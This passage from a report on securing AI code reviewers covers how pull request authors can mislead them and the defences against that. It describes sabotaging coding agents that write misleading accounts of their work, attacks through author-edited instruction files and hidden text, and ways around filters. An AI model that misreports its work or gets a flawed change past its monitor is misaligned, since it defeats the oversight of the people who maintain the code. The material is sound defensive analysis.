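| Comments and linked issues | the author, colleagues and, on public projects, often strangers | statements about code it can open |
| Other repository files | earlier contributors, who may include the author | whether documents and comments match the code |
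| Dependencies | outside developers | the code, if a copy is available |
| Test output | the test software, running tests the author may have written | the results, by running the tests again |
| Work record | the coding agent and the software that logs its actions | statements about the code, and many of the results |
| Reviewer's instruction files | earlier contributors or the author, depending on the version | very little, since its job is to follow them |

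The description helps the reviewer by explaining what the change is for, but it also gives the author some influence over what else the reviewer reads. According to GitHub, Copilot is more likely to consult connected services, such as an issue tracker, when the description refers to items in them. Authors have less influence once the review is finished because Copilot does not see replies to its comments. They can't use a reply to get a correct warning withdrawn, or to give Copilot a good explanation.

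Most repository files went through an earlier review, so there is some reason to trust them more than the change itself. That reason is weaker for files the change also edits. Sun and colleagues retrieved similar code from such files.

Dependencies are outside packages that a program uses, and often nobody on the team has read their code. GitHub says its coding agent checks each dependency it adds against a database of malware reports and serious vulnerabilities. This catches problems that somebody has already reported.

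Test output can be less independent than it seems, because the author may have written or changed the tests, and the output can include text from those tests. Tests that the change doesn't modify are better evidence.

The work record mixes the agent's own account with entries that other software creates. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (2026) describes software-created logs that include the user's request, decisions to approve or refuse an action, tool call results, and the network connections that a filter allowed or blocked. An agent can write a misleading message about its work, but it does not write the log entry for a blocked connection. When security software reports unusual activity by Codex, another AI agent examines these logs and passes its analysis to OpenAI's security team.

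Luo and colleagues got higher recall when they gave the reviewer the request and the agent's messages than when they offered it the full record, but the messages are the part a sabotaging agent could most easily use to mislead the reviewer.

### Statements the reviewer can check

Adding the author's text is less risky when the reviewer can also open the code and run it, because it can then check false statements. Suppose the description of the spending-limit change states that every caller handles an empty value. A reviewer that sees only the diff has to believe this or ignore it, but a review agent can search for the callers, open the payment code and see that it is false. The false statement about hooks in cattrs even helped the reviewer by giving it something to test.

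Some statements concern things outside the repository, such as claims that a customer asked for the change or that a supplier's service never sends a negative amount. The reviewer might find the customer's request in an issue that somebody else wrote. If it can't find independent support, it has only the author's word, which is a poor reason to drop a suspicion.

Anthropic's Code Review and OpenAI's *Codex Security* both test likely vulnerabilities before reporting them. But if a false statement keeps the reviewer from suspecting a flaw, these tests can't catch it.

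### Which version of the instructions to use

Many teams keep instruction files for their AI reviewer in the repository, which might explain which odd-looking patterns are intentional or which parts of the program need close scrutiny. An open pull request involves two versions of these files. One is on the base branch, the trusted version of the project that the change would be merged into, and the other is on the author's branch.

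Copilot used to read its review instructions from the base branch. In July 2026, GitHub switched it to the author's branch so that developers could test new instructions before merging them (GitHub, 2026). This also lets a malicious author edit the instructions Copilot follows when reviewing their change.

This became more important in September, when Copilot became able to approve changes. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that these approvals can count towards the number a project requires to merge. The feature is off by default, a new commit cancels an earlier approval, and administrators choose which file paths Copilot may approve. A team that turns it on could exclude the instruction files from those paths, which should mean a person has to approve any change to them.

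Anthropic took the opposite approach in the software that runs Claude Code on GitHub. According to *CVE-2026-47751*, an entry in OSV's public vulnerability database, the software has restored some of Claude's configuration from the base branch before Claude starts since version 1.0.74. For workflows that run with a project's secrets, Anthropic's *Security* page recommends putting the base version in the main working folder and, if Claude needs the changed files, putting those in a separate folder.

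This arrangement loses little context, since Claude can still read everything in the change. The main drawback is that when a pull request updates the rules along with the code, for example by adding a module and guidelines for it, the reviewer will still apply the old guidelines from the base branch. Developers also have to merge new instructions before they can see how well those instructions work.

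### Limiting what a misled reviewer can do

OWASP advises designers to assume that an attack will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model can do when that happens. David C relays a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. Under this rule, a model reviewing a stranger's pull request would have no passwords and could not merge code.

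In OpenAI's sample set-up, Codex runs in a job that can only read the repository, and a second job, which doesn't use a model, posts the review. This protects the code, but without credentials the reviewer can't consult private issues or internal design documents the way Atlassian's reviewer does when it searches Jira.

Having the reviewer run code in a sandbox limits the damage further. The sandbox restricts which files the code can change and which computers it can contact, which helps keep secrets from leaking and protects other systems if the code under review is malicious. Copilot's reviews now run behind a firewall by default, but GitHub says the firewall doesn't yet work on customers' own machines. OpenAI warns that its read-only setting isn't enough to protect secrets, because Codex still runs with elevated privileges.

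Closing the network prevents checks that need the internet. Claude Opus 5 confirmed the yt-dlp bug by fetching archived web pages, which it couldn't have done on a closed network. Even ordinary tests may fail unless the team installs the necessary packages before the review starts. When OpenAI's staff use Codex, the company allows connections to expected sites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. This keeps some outside information available, but someone has to maintain the lists of sites.

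Limited permissions and isolation don't protect a reviewer's verdict, because a reviewer that can't change files can still report that a flawed change is sound.

### Controlling what the reviewer reads

Filtering the input does more to protect the verdict. Anthropic's software removes text that a human reviewer would not normally see on the page, such as HTML comments and invisible characters, so little useful context is lost. But *Security* warns that attackers may find new ways around the filter. David C is more sceptical of filters that search for known phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording a message.

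Operators can also restrict whose comments the model reads. Anthropic lets them list the permitted users, and GitHub's coding agent never receives comments from people without write access (permission to change the repository). These restrictions exclude outsiders who might try to mislead the model, but they also exclude outsiders who have noticed a real flaw, as Freund did in xz.

Other restrictions apply to whole pull requests. Anthropic describes its open-source security reviewer as "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and recommends it only for trusted pull requests. Anthropic says its commercial Code Review examines changes from forks, the separate copies of a project that outsiders commonly use, only when someone asks for a review. But a sabotage monitor has to review changes from untrusted authors, and many of these rules don't protect against an employee or a coding agent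 that already has write access.

### Human approval and logs

If a person must approve each change, one misled model can't get a change merged by itself. GitHub does not let its coding agent approve or merge pull requests, and the person who asked the agent for the work can't approve them either. In an Anthropic course on AI review, someone responsible for the affected code likewise approves each change.

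In May 2026, the US cyber-security agency CISA published guidance on AI agents with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK (CISA, 2026). According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the guidance advises building in security controls from the outset and starting with lower-risk tasks. By that standard, an AI reviewer should comment on changes for some time before it approves any.

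Human approval leaves the model's context intact, but it takes time. Code output per engineer at Anthropic grew by 200% in a year, and its customers report that many pull requests are skimmed rather than read carefully. Approval after a skim adds little protection. In the experiment with a sabotaging agent, most of the developers who ignored a correct warning had barely looked at the code. People also read the same descriptions and comments as the model, so the author's text can mislead them too.

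Logs help a team investigate when these protections fail. David C recommends recording enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. An attacker will probably need several attempts, and failed tool calls may reveal the early ones. The logs need protection because full output can contain passwords and other secrets. According to *Security*, anyone can read that output on a public GitHub project.
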